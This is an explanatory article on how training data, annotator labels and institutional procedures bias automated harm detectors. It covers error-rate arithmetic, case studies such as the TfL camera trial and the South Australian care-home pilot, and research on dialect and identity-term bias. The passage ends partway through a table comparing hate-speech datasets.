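# How Training Data and Institutional Inequity Bias AI Harm Detection, and How Bias Audits Work

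## What harm detectors do and how they go wrong

A harm detector is an automated tool that flags a text, person, family or scene as showing signs of harm or a risk of harm. The harm may be abuse, neglect, self-harm, hate or violence. A flag means a case needs attention, and a staff member usually decides what to do about it. Online platforms, child-welfare agencies, hospitals, schools and nursing homes use these tools mainly because they have more posts, reports and camera footage than their staff can review. Detectors flag some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones. A detector is biased if it makes these mistakes more often for one group of people than for another.

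The most familiar detectors are text classifiers, which sort writing into categories such as hateful or threatening. One is Google's Perspective API, which scores online comments for toxicity. Publishers and platforms have used it for years, though it will close on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Other detectors work from records about people. Some child-welfare agencies use risk scores for maltreatment. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff see a family's score while they screen calls, according to *Protecting the vulnerable, or automating harm?* in The Daily Record. Suicide-risk models use medical records in a similar way, and the US Department of Veterans Affairs runs one called REACH VET. Schools buy monitoring software such as Gaggle, which scans what students write on school accounts for signs that they might hurt themselves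 or others (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*).

Transport for London (TfL) tried using cameras to detect aggression at Willesden Green Underground station from October 2022 to September 2023. Software analysed the existing CCTV footage and sent alerts to supervisors' screens. TfL had wanted to detect aggression directly but was "unable to successfully detect" it (quoted in Techdirt's *Transport For London Adds AI To Its Cameras To Bust Fare Jumpers*), partly because it lacked training data. The software looked for raised arms instead, because people often raise their arms in violent situations. *Smart Stations*, TfL's own review, lists "Arms raised, acts of aggression" among the triggers. Some of the people flagged had only raised their arms, according to PoliticsHome's *Test tube*.

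Most harm detectors rely on a proxy for harm, though this may not be obvious. The software registers a word, a movement or an entry in a file, and an institution treats it as a sign of the harm it cares about.

### From labels to a response

Perspective, a harm detector used on web forums, was trained on internet comments that Google had asked people to rate on a scale from very toxic to very healthy. Discourse, which makes forum software, repeats a definition of a toxic comment in its documentation as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that may drive people out of a discussion. The ratings are the labels, meaning the answers attached to the training examples. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, so the model reproduces the raters' idea of toxicity.

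The model gives each new comment a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a set threshold, the Discourse plugin flags the comment and sends it to the moderators. The default thresholds are fairly high, but the forum's administrator can change them. A moderator then reads the flagged comment and decides whether to keep or remove it.

Large platforms run longer versions of the same sequence. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four stages: labeling, detection, human review with appeals, and auditing. Platforms now use large language models at every stage, but running one on every post is often too slow and too expensive. So they tend to screen everything with small, fast models and use the large ones only for doubtful cases such as sarcasm.

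A Canadian case shows how much depends on the people who review what a detector flags. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had described gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, The Decoder reported. OpenAI's standard for a referral required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Management judged that the account did not meet it, and OpenAI banned the user without telling the police. Months later the user became the prime suspect in a mass shooting that killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026).

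The software had flagged the right account, and the error came when people applied a second threshold for referral. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's minister of artificial intelligence that the company had loosened its referral criteria because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary added that OpenAI would report the same account under the new criteria. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the current procedure. Trained reviewers read the flagged conversation and its context, then dismiss the case, ban the account or escalate. Only a small subset of cases reaches the investigators who consider whether to call the police. An audit that tests only the model will miss errors introduced or corrected in those later steps.

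### Counting the errors

Suppose an agency runs a detector on 10,000 cases, of which 100 are harmful. The detector correctly flags 80 of the harmful cases and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly harmful, which is 1% in this table. The false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that the tool does not flag, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it does flag, here 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful, here 80 out of 575, or 14%.

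So a tool that catches four-fifths of the harm and clears 95% of the harmless cases is still wrong about six flags in every seven. The reason is the base rate. Harmless cases outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, and a small share of a very large group is a lot of cases. In symbols, with base rate *b*, false negative rate *m* and false positive rate *f*:

precision = (1 − *m*)*b* / [(1 − *m*)*b* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

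The same tool's precision rises to 64% when 10% of cases are harmful. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because a tool that never flagged anything would get 99% of the cases in the table right, while this tool gets about 95% right.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harm through. If a stricter setting brought the false positive rate down to 1% but caught only 50 of the harmful cases, the agency would have 149 flags, about a third of them right, and 50 missed cases instead of 20. Which setting is better depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. The institution has to make that judgement itself, however much training data it has.

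Averages also hide differences between groups. The 5% in the example could be the average of a 4% false positive rate for four-fifths of the harmless people and a 9% rate for the remaining fifth. The smaller group would then be over-flagged, meaning that it has a higher false positive rate than the other group. A group is under-detected if it has a higher false negative rate, and one group can be both over-flagged and under-detected.

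It is often hard to establish which cases were truly harmful. At Willesden Green, supervisors could mark an alert as valid with action required, valid with no action required, or invalid, and "invalid" meant that the software had misidentified a behaviour on TfL's list. Under that rule, an alert for raised arms is valid even if the passenger was only stretching, although it is a false positive if the aim is to detect aggression. False negative rates are very hard to measure when the harm is rare. The software was also supposed to spot weapons, and a police officer brought firearms to the station to help train it, but no real incident occurred during the trial, as PoliticsHome noted, so nobody could check whether the software would have caught one.

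### A camera pilot in two care homes

One of the fuller public records of a detector failing in daily use comes from South Australia. In 2015 a hidden camera exposed a carer's abuse of a resident in an Adelaide nursing home, and the state later decided to try automated monitoring. The pilot ran from March 2021 to March 2022 at two sites operated by SA Health, the state's health department: Northgate House, a specialist residential mental health service, and the aged-care service at Mount Pleasant District Hospital. SA Health commissioned the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to evaluate it.

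Cameras and microphones covered the common areas and the bedrooms of residents who agreed, or whose guardians did. This included 41 of the 57 residents, according to InnovationAus' *‘Botched’ aged care AI camera trial generates 12,000 false alerts*. The software was meant to detect falls, calls for help, screams and an event called "assist". When it registered one, it texted an off-site monitoring centre, where an operator contacted the care staff. The operators saw no footage, according to Alalouff's *AI video surveillance care home trial produced too many false alarms*, so only the staff on the floor could check whether an alert was true.

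Over the year the system raised more than 12,000 alerts that nobody could verify as true events. SA Health and the two sites had expected about 10 false alerts a day and got roughly three times as many, according to iTnews' *South Australia's aged care AI trial produced 12,000 false alarms*. PwC traced a high percentage of them to carers dropping to one knee to help a resident, movements the software classified as falls. PwC observed that the system was detecting what its makers had programmed it to detect, but could not reliably tell those events from similar movements that are normal in a care home.

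According to PwC, the system flagged the resident's fall that summaries of the pilot often mention as a missed incident, but staff did not respond. By the final months they could no longer answer every alert, and this one looked like all the others. The Daily Record counts the incident against the cameras. The system itself missed many more events. Alalouff reports that it detected less than 2% of actual events between July and December 2021 and 22% between January and March 2022, its best months, so its false negative rate was above 98% in the first period and 78% in the second. Adjusting a model's threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, but a poor enough model produces many false positives and many false negatives.

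The errors were also unevenly distributed. PwC found that the system was more likely to flag residents who moved around their rooms a lot or vocalised often and loudly, and that cluttered rooms tended to produce more alerts than bare ones. The "assist" label was originally "violence", and InDaily's *Thousands of false alerts in ‘botched’ aged care CCTV trial* (2022) reports that carers felt the alerts implied they were abusers until the label was changed.

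PwC did not test the capability of the technology itself, and it thought the pilot might have allowed too little time to adapt the system to a care home. It found no evidence that the system had made care better or worse. Residents were mostly untroubled by the false alerts, and some found the extra visits comforting. Parliament of South Australia's *Aged-Care CCTV Trial* (2022) reports that SA Health spent A$839,564 against a budget of A$785,000, then left the equipment in place but switched off. The pilot covered two sites and one product from 2021, so it is weak evidence about the cameras a care home could buy today. The problem of a true alert getting lost among many false ones is more general, because it arises when harms are rare and staff are limited.

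### Who pays for the errors

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the institution does next. When the South Australian government attacked the pilot, the opposition's spokesperson for ageing, Penny Pratt, replied that some residents had been "over attended to", which was still better than doing nothing. She had a point, as long as a false positive only means that a nurse checks on a resident.

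In October 2025 an AI surveillance system at a Baltimore County high school mistook a student's bag of Doritos for a gun while four teenagers were waiting for a ride home after football practice (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). School officials looked at the footage, recognised the bag and cancelled the alert within about two minutes, according to Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*. Police still came in at least six cars, and some officers had their guns drawn. The students, who have sued, allege that officers handcuffed and searched them. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found no bias in the system and faulted the school's procedures. A single false alarm could hardly have shown bias, because bias is a difference in rates between groups.

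In child welfare, a false positive can mean an investigation of a family that has done nothing wrong. On a platform, it can mean a deleted post or a closed account, and if one group's harmless posts are deleted more often, that group has less of a voice. Detectors can also silence people before they write anything, which error rates don't measure. Students at a Kansas high school that uses Gaggle ask each other "Will this get Gaggled?" before they write, according to The Washington Post's *AI safety tool sparks student backlash after flagging art as porn* (2025).

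A false negative leaves someone without protection, such as a child whose report nobody follows up, the target of a threat, or a resident who has fallen. False negatives are harder to see than false positives because a person the tool wrongly flags may well find out and complain, whereas a person it passes over may never learn that it assessed the case. Institutions face pressure to reduce both kinds of error, often one after the other. OpenAI loosened its criteria for contacting police after Tumbler Ridge, which will send more police to the doors of people who were never going to hurt anyone.

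### Three sources of bias

Why should these errors fall more heavily on some groups? Much of the answer lies in the data.

A group is underrepresented when its share of the training data is smaller than its share of the people on whom an institution uses the tool. The model has few examples of how members of that group write, move or live, and may misclassify them. In the South Australian pilot, part of the training used movements that the technology company's own staff acted out on site, which differ from how frail residents and their carers move.

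Label bias means the labels are wrong more often, or wrong in a particular direction, for one group. If raters tend to mark harmless comments in one dialect as toxic, the model learns to do the same, and it will appear accurate when tested against those raters' labels. Collecting more comments in that dialect does not help if the same raters label them.

A proxy is a recorded feature that reveals a protected trait, as a neighbourhood can reveal race. If an agency deletes race from its files but keeps the addresses, the model can still use much of the information about race.

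## When an unbalanced training set causes biased errors, and when it does not

A detector sometimes makes more mistakes about one group than another because it was trained on too little data about that group. But two recent experiments, one on dialect and one mostly on records about people, found that a group's share of the training data could fall a long way before the errors against it rose much. Wrong labels increased errors sooner. What training optimises explains these results.

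### What training minimises

The loss is a number for how wrong a model's output is on one example. Training adjusts the model to make the average loss over the whole training set as small as possible. If the set contains several groups, and group *g* makes up a share *p*<sub>g</sub> of the examples and has an average loss of *L*<sub>g</sub>, then

average loss = *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + *p*₃*L*₃ + …

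Each group counts toward the total training loss in proportion to its size. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, 2018) pointed out that minority groups contribute less to this total and so tend to end up with higher losses. If a group makes up 0.5% of the data, misclassifying every member adds only half a percentage point to the model's average error rate.

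Suppose training selects whichever of two rules has the lower average error. Rule A is wrong about 5% of the majority and everyone in the small group, and rule B is wrong about 6% of both. If the small group makes up 0.5% of the data, rule A has an average error of about 5.5% and rule B has 6%, so training selects rule A. Rule B has the lower average error only when the group's share exceeds roughly 1%.

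A small share of the training data does not always lead to this result. A third rule that misjudged 5% of each group would beat A and B at any share, and training would only need enough examples to find it. If the rule that works for the majority also works for the small group, leaving that group out of the data entirely would not harm it. So a group's share alone is not enough to predict how a model will treat that group.

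Hashimoto and colleagues also showed that the disparity can grow. People who get poor results from a product tend to stop using it, so the next round of training data contains even fewer of them. The researchers tested a text autocomplete system, but a comment filter that kept removing one community's harmless posts could plausibly drive people away too.

### Words that become signals of harm

A group can appear fairly often in the training data but mostly in harmful examples. An early toxicity model from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, gave high scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the problem to the training set, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

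About 9.6% of the comments in their test sample were toxic. If the same was true of the training set, about 58% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). A model that labeled every comment containing the word as toxic would therefore have been right more often than not on this data. The word "black" was much weaker evidence of toxicity, since it appeared in 0.7% of toxic comments and 0.6% of all comments.

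Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages containing the affected words, enough to bring each word's balance of toxic and harmless examples in line with the whole dataset. They took the passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were harmless, and had 1,000 labelled to check; 99.5% were harmless. They also balanced the passages by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. They trained each version of the model ten times and tested it on 77,000 sentences made by inserting different identity terms into templates.

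The additions cut the total difference in false positive rates between identity terms by 29%, though most of the disparity remained. A control model that received 4,620 random Wikipedia passages got slightly worse, so the improvement came from the choice of examples, not the extra volume. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed. The test was simple, since it used sentences built from templates. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) compared Perspective's first toxicity model with a later one built using this remedy and also found that the bias was reduced but still present.

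Developers can sometimes correct the balance without new text. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, gave some training examples more weight than others, so that the identity terms no longer predicted the label. Their method and Jigsaw's both need a list of the terms in advance, so neither helps with words missing from the list.

### A dataset written by a handful of people

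Hate speech datasets can also contain thousands of harmful examples from very few authors. One of the most widely used is a collection of about 16,000 tweets that Waseem and Hovy labelled as racist, sexist or neither. *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) found that eight users had written all the racist tweets, and that one of the eight had written more than 90% of them. Two users had written 65% of all the tweets labelled hateful.

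Other counts differ a little, probably because some of the tweets had disappeared by the time Arango and colleagues retrieved them. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (2020) reports that a single user wrote 99% of the racist tweets. *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* (2018) found 1,927 racist tweets from one account and concluded that the sample could not represent racism as such.

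A model trained on such data can learn one person's favourite topics and turns of phrase, and then do well on a test set containing more of that person's tweets. Two leading models had reported F1 scores above 90% on this dataset (F1 combines precision with the share of harmful cases caught). The scores fell below 80% when Arango and colleagues corrected some methodological errors, and below 44% when they tested the models only on users who had not appeared in training. Adding tweets from another dataset and capping the number from each user made the models generalise better.

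They measured overall performance here and did not compare groups. Still, a detector that learned to recognize racism from one person's writing will probably miss racism aimed at people that person never wrote about. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* raises a related concern that most classifiers partly learn a right-wing style of speech, because researchers have collected more abuse from far-right than far-left communities.

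### Dialect in image-prompt filters

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) is the most direct recent test of underrepresentation in a harm detector. It studies the filters that screen requests to image generators, starting with 4,616 prompts in standard American English, 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless. A language model then rewrote each one in five other varieties of English, which produced 23,080 dialect prompts. One variety was African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety spoken by many Black Americans. Each dialect prompt has the same meaning as its standard version, so a difference in how often a filter flags the two versions should come from the wording.

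They ran the prompts through NSFW-T, an open-source filter that flags any prompt that scores above 0.5. The table gives its error rates, calculated from the differences they report.

| Variety of English | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 28.4% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 23.9% |
| African American | 32.4% | 11.9% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 25.9% |
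| Indian | 15.7% | 30.6% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 26.8% |

The filter wrongly flagged the same harmless prompts about twice as often in AAE as in standard English, and nearly three times as often in Chicano English. It also missed fewer of the harmful prompts in AAE, much as if its threshold for flagging were lower for AAE speakers. Indian English made almost no difference to the false positive rate, and Jamaican English halved it.

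The filter was responding to features of the dialect, rather than reacting badly to any text it had rarely seen. Kim and colleagues tested this by adding random typing errors to the standard prompts until each had moved as far from the original as the dialect version had, according to a separate model that represents texts as points in space. The typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a percentage point on average, while Chicano English raised it by 28 points. The match is imperfect because distance in the separate model may differ from distance in NSFW-T's own representation, but the difference in error rates is very large. The Jamaican result supports the same conclusion, because prompts in an unfamiliar variety got fewer false flags.

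Other filters behaved differently. LatentGuard caught more of the harmful prompts in four of the five dialects. Kim and colleagues call this over-flagging, although that term usually means flagging harmless prompts. The filter's false positive rate on AAE also roughly doubled, to 8%. OpenAI's moderation tool almost never flagged harmless prompts in any variety, but it caught 27% of the harmful prompts in AAE and 25% in Jamaican English, compared with 30% in standard English. It also caught fewer harmful prompts in Bavarian than in standard German, and fewer in Egyptian Arabic than in Modern Standard Arabic.

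#### Retraining at different ratios

To find a cause of this disparity, Kim and colleagues trained new filters with the same architecture as NSFW-T, each on about 4,150 prompts, and varied the share of prompts in standard English. They trained ten filters at each ratio. They kept all versions of a prompt together in either the training data or the test data, so that no filter was tested on a translation of a prompt it had trained on.

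They also tried group-balanced sampling, which changes how often training uses each part of the dataset without changing the dataset itself. They divided the prompts into 12 groups, one for each combination of language variety and label, and trained the model on small batches of 16 prompts. When the dataset is 99.5% standard English, a dialect prompt appears about once in every 12 batches under ordinary sampling. Group-balanced sampling draws equally from the 12 groups, so an average batch contains about 13 dialect prompts, and the same few dialect prompts repeat often. This is equivalent to replacing each group's share of the data with 1/12 in the formula for average loss.

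In the next table, the gap is the average difference in false positive rate between a dialect and standard English, in percentage points, with the standard deviation across the ten runs. The numbers of dialect prompts are calculated from the size of the training set.

| Standard English in training data | Dialect prompts (approx.) | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, group-balanced sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
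| 100% | 0 | 11.5 ± 7.4 | not possible |
| 99.5% | 21 | 5.2 ± 6.8 | 3.0 ± 5.6 |
| 99% | 42 | 0.1 ± 0.3 | 0.1 ± 0.2 |
| 98% | 83 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| 97.5% | 104 | 0.2 ± 0.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| 17% (equal shares) | 3,460 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | not needed |

The gap is large when the training data contains no dialect prompts, and it is nearly gone by the time they make up 1% of the data. Without them, the filters averaged 95% accuracy overall but 68% on the worst group.

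When 99.5% of the training data was standard English, group-balanced sampling reduced the average gap from 5.2 to 3.0 points, but this improvement was smaller than the variation between runs. Some filters failed badly on dialect and others did not, even though their training data had the same make-up. Kim and colleagues also tried GroupDRO, which uses balanced batches and minimises the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss. It reduced the gap to 2.9 points, almost the same as group-balanced sampling alone.

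A 1% share may not be enough in other settings. The training set stayed the same size throughout, so the share and number of dialect prompts fell together, and the experiment does not show which mattered. In a dataset of ten million posts, a 0.5% share would still be 50,000 posts. The task was also easy. With equal shares, the retrained filters classified more than 99.9% of test prompts correctly, whereas NSFW-T as released had wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless standard ones. All the harmless prompts were expanded photo captions and the harmful ones came from a different collection, so differences in style may have helped the filters tell them apart. A harder task might need far more dialect data.

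A language model wrote the dialect prompts, and no native speakers checked them. Kim and colleagues had a second model translate every prompt back into standard English, and OpenAI's moderation tool classified the original and the back-translation the same way in 98.9% of cases. That is decent evidence that the dialect prompts kept the original meaning, but it doesn't show that anyone talks this way. Finally, the retraining shows that a dataset almost entirely in standard English can produce this kind of gap, but not whether such a dataset caused the gap in NSFW-T as released.

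### Removing a group or mislabelling it

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, did something similar for models that mostly work from records about people. They used seven public datasets, one of them for two comparisons, which gave eight settings. In each setting they damaged the training data in a controlled way and tested the model on unaltered data.

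They used two measures of damage to the training data. The underrepresentation factor *u* is the share of the disadvantaged group that they removed, so *u* = 1 means they removed the whole group. The flip factor *f* is the share of that group's positive labels that they changed to negative. They then measured the equal-opportunity gap, which is the share of truly positive cases the model correctly identifies in the advantaged group minus the same share in the disadvantaged group.

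"Positive" mostly means a good outcome here. In the Compas dataset, which covers criminal defendants, it means the person did not reoffend. When the model gets a positive case wrong, it marks a harmless person as a risk, so the gap is a difference in false positive rates for detecting risk. In the two medical datasets, "positive" means that a disease or skin condition is present, so the gap is a difference in missed cases.

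The table gives the gaps in percentage points for the main model in each setting. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change from the original.

| Prediction and groups compared | Original gap | Group removed (*u* = 1) | 20% flipped (*f* = 0.2) | All flipped (*f* = 1) | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, men and women | 8 | 21* | 21* | 55* | 0.93 |
| Income, married and unmarried | 36 | 29* | 43* | 63* | 0.99 |
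| Reoffending, white and Black | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Local violent crime, white and other | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67* | 0.98 |
| Employment, white and other | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
| Credit, over 25 and younger | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25* | 0.79 |
| Chest disease, men and women | 1 | 6* | 9* | 48* | 1.00 |
| Skin condition, light and dark skin | 9 | 11 | 16* | 28* | 0.89 |

Removing the whole group significantly widened the gap in two of the eight settings and narrowed it in one. Removing 80% of the group changed no gap by more than three points. Flipping a fifth of the group's positive labels significantly widened the gap in four settings, and flipping all of them did so in six, often by a large amount.

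Ceccon and colleagues go further and suggest that with mildly biased labels it may be better to leave a group out of the training data. The evidence for this is thin. With 20% of the labels flipped, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six settings, but in five of those the difference was within the variation between runs. The sixth compared married and unmarried people, and there leaving the group out had also helped when the labels were correct.

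#### How proxies concentrate the damage

The last column of the table shows how well a second model could predict a person's group from the remaining data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Flipped labels widened the gap most where this figure was high. A model that can recognise the group can learn that its members rarely get a positive label, and so predict fewer positives for that group alone. When every positive label for women in the chest X-ray data was flipped, the share of diseased women the model detected fell from 44% to 3%, while the share for men rose from 46% to 52%.

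Where proxies are weak, bad labels for one group also increase errors for the other. In the reoffending data, flipping every positive label for Black defendants raised the share of non-reoffenders wrongly marked as risks from 15% to 78% among white defendants and from 32% to 93% among Black defendants. The gap between the groups hardly changed, so comparing the groups alone would have missed the increase in errors for both.

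Ceccon and colleagues also removed the features that most revealed group membership, one at a time, from the income and employment data. As group membership became harder to infer, flipped labels had less effect on the gap, especially in the income data, where the proxies had initially been strong.

### Why the two experiments agree

Kim and colleagues blame imbalance for the bias they found, while Ceccon and colleagues think people overemphasise it. Their results conflict less than their conclusions, because in both cases the harm came when a group was absent or almost absent from the training data. In the comparison of men's and women's incomes, removing 80% of the women left them at about 9% of the training data and changed the gap by one point. Removing the rest widened it by another 12 points. Kim and colleagues looked at the range between 9% and zero and found the problem below 1%.

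In most of Ceccon and colleagues' settings, a group could be nearly or entirely absent from the training data without much effect, probably because the same rule worked for everyone. A record of schooling, age and disability has the same fields whatever a person's race, and if those fields predict employment in much the same way for each group, a model trained on white people will do about as well for others. Dialect, however, changes the input itself. A harmless sentence in Chicano English contains spellings and constructions that a filter trained only on standard English has not learned to treat as harmless, so it may score them as signs of harm.

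Imbalance matters most when a group's harmless cases produce different model inputs from other groups' harmless cases and few of them are in the training data. Text, speech and video detectors are more prone to this problem than tools that work from standard forms. But this explanation comes from comparing two studies with different tasks and models, and none of Ceccon and colleagues' settings involved text. Nobody has yet shown whether it holds for a large moderation dataset.

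### When adding data helps

Adding data helps most when a group is nearly missing from the training set, and the most useful additions are correctly labelled harmless examples. These train the model not to treat a dialect or an identity term as a sign of harm. If only a few people wrote the abusive examples, the remedy is to add examples from other authors, since thousands more tweets from the same accounts would do little.

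More data does not correct label bias, whether the labels come from raters who mark harmless African American English comments as toxic or from child-welfare records that reflect unequal scrutiny by the agencies that made them. Rebalancing can even make the bias worse by giving labeling mistakes more weight. In Kim and colleagues' dataset, which was 99.5% standard English, group-balanced sampling gave each dialect prompt about 170 times the weight it had in ordinary training, so one wrong label among the 21 dialect prompts would have had a considerable effect on training.

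Tests that use the same biased labels will not reveal the problem. This is partly why Ceccon and colleagues recommend using scarce, carefully labelled data from disadvantaged groups for testing first and training second, though they warn against treating their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. The advice suits harm detectors well, because three hundred harmless cases from a small group may have almost no effect on a detector trained on several million examples, but they are enough to estimate a false positive rate of around 10% to within three or four percentage points.

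## How annotators' judgements become the detector's standard

Label bias in a text detector begins with its annotators, the people who label the training examples. The best evidence of how this bias arises comes from research on hate speech, and most of that evidence concerns African American English (AAE).

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report that Perspective scored "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95% for toxicity and "I saw him yesterday" at under 10%, although speakers of African American English (AAE) understand both as harmless. Perspective's annotators had seen only the text of each comment, with no information about who wrote it.

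### How a tweet gets its label

Research teams usually hire crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Founta and colleagues had them label about 100,000 tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or normal, with five workers reading each tweet. Thomas Davidson and others built a smaller dataset in 2017, in which at least three workers labelled each of 24,783 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Many later detectors and experiments use one or both datasets.

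Workers labelling the 2017 dataset were told to judge the whole tweet in its likely context, not by any one word, however offensive. Many still marked tweets as offensive when they contained the n-word spelled with a final "-a", though Black speakers typically use that spelling innocuously. A worker who sees one tweet by a stranger has very little context. Nearly half of Founta and colleagues' workers were in Venezuela, and it is unclear whether anyone checked that their English was good enough for the task.

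The researchers then settle disagreements by majority vote. Suppose that a share *q* of the available annotators would recognise a certain tweet as friendly, and everyone else would call it offensive. If five annotators are picked at random, the chance that the friendly reading wins is

10*q*³(1 − *q*)² + 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) + *q*⁵

With *q* at 15%, this comes to about 2.7%. So a reading shared by roughly one annotator in seven almost disappears from the labels, and recruiting a few more people who know the dialect will change little if they remain a small minority on each panel. The final label is also the same whether the vote was 5–0 or 3–2.

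Annotators sometimes disagree out of carelessness rather than a difference of opinion. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes an algorithm that tries to tell the two apart by checking how consistently each annotator labels similar language. If someone always labels a certain kind of comment as harmless, that probably reflects their opinion, so the labels can stay in the dataset.

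Annotators' ratings also vary with their beliefs. In a 2022 experiment by Sap and others, reviewed in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), annotators with more racist beliefs tended to find anti-Black language less toxic, and AAE more toxic, than other annotators did. Schöpke-Gonzalez, Kim and Hemphill (2025), in *Embracing Training Dataset Bias for Automated Harmful Detection*, asked 2,180 Americans whether 101 social media comments were harmful. Religion and political party affected the answers most, followed by political ideology, and then identities such as race, age and gender. Recruiting annotators by race alone may therefore miss much of the disagreement. But the researchers did not choose the comments to test dialect, and familiarity with a dialect probably affects how people judge it more than party does.

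### From the labels to the detector

Sap and colleagues traced the bias from the labels into trained models. They first estimated how likely each tweet in the two datasets was to be in AAE, using a language model built from 60 million geolocated tweets and census data. The AAE estimate correlated at 0.42 with the "offensive" label in the 2017 dataset and at 0.35 with the "abusive" label in Founta and colleagues' dataset. Its correlation with the "hate speech" labels was much weaker, and slightly negative in the 2017 data. Annotators seem mostly to have mistaken AAE for rude language rather than hate speech.

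A correlation in the labels could in principle be accurate, so the errors of classifiers trained on those labels matter more. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on tweets it had not seen. The one trained on the 2017 data wrongly marked 46% of non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English, meaning English typical of mostly white areas. It also missed 8% of toxic tweets in white-aligned English, compared with 1% in AAE. The other classifier wrongly marked 26% of non-abusive AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in white-aligned English.

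These figures are calculated as if the annotators' labels were correct, so if some of the AAE tweets they labelled offensive were harmless, the real false positive rate was even higher. Overall accuracy on the 2017 data was better for AAE, at 94% against 88%, so comparing accuracy alone would have suggested that the classifier worked better for AAE speakers.

Sap and colleagues then ran both classifiers on tweets from outside the training datasets. In a collection of 56 million, the classifiers were about twice as likely to label AAE tweets offensive or abusive as white-aligned ones. In a second collection, users had reported their race in a survey, and the classifier trained on the 2017 data was 1.5 times as likely to label Black users' tweets offensive as white users'. This difference is probably smaller because many Black people do not tweet in AAE. Nobody had labelled the tweets in either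 collection for harm, so the comparison assumes that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in the other.

#### Telling annotators the dialect

The study ended with an experiment on the annotators. Sap and colleagues collected five judgements of each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different workers for each condition. The control group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw its likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the share of judgements of AAE tweets that were a plain "yes".

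| Information shown | Could offend someone | Offends the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

One added line of context reduced "yes" answers to the first question by about a fifth, and thinking about race reduced them by more. On the second question, only the race condition made a statistically significant difference.

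The tweets in the experiment were the same, so the results show that part of the problem lies in how annotators read them. They do not show which labels were right. Three-quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced, which might have led them to excuse a few abusive tweets. Sap and colleagues did not train a detector on the new labels, so it is unknown how much of the gap this method would remove.

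### Do expert annotators do better?

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested five datasets with very different annotators, which helps show whether better-qualified annotators avoid the problem. They trained the same simple kind of classifier on each dataset, then compared how often each classifier flagged tweets from users who mostly wrote in black-aligned English (close to AAE) and from users who mostly wrote in white-aligned English.

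| Dataset | Annotators | Label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | The researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson and others, 2017 | US crowdworkers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| | | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Golbeck and colleagues | The researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
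| Founta and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| | | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |

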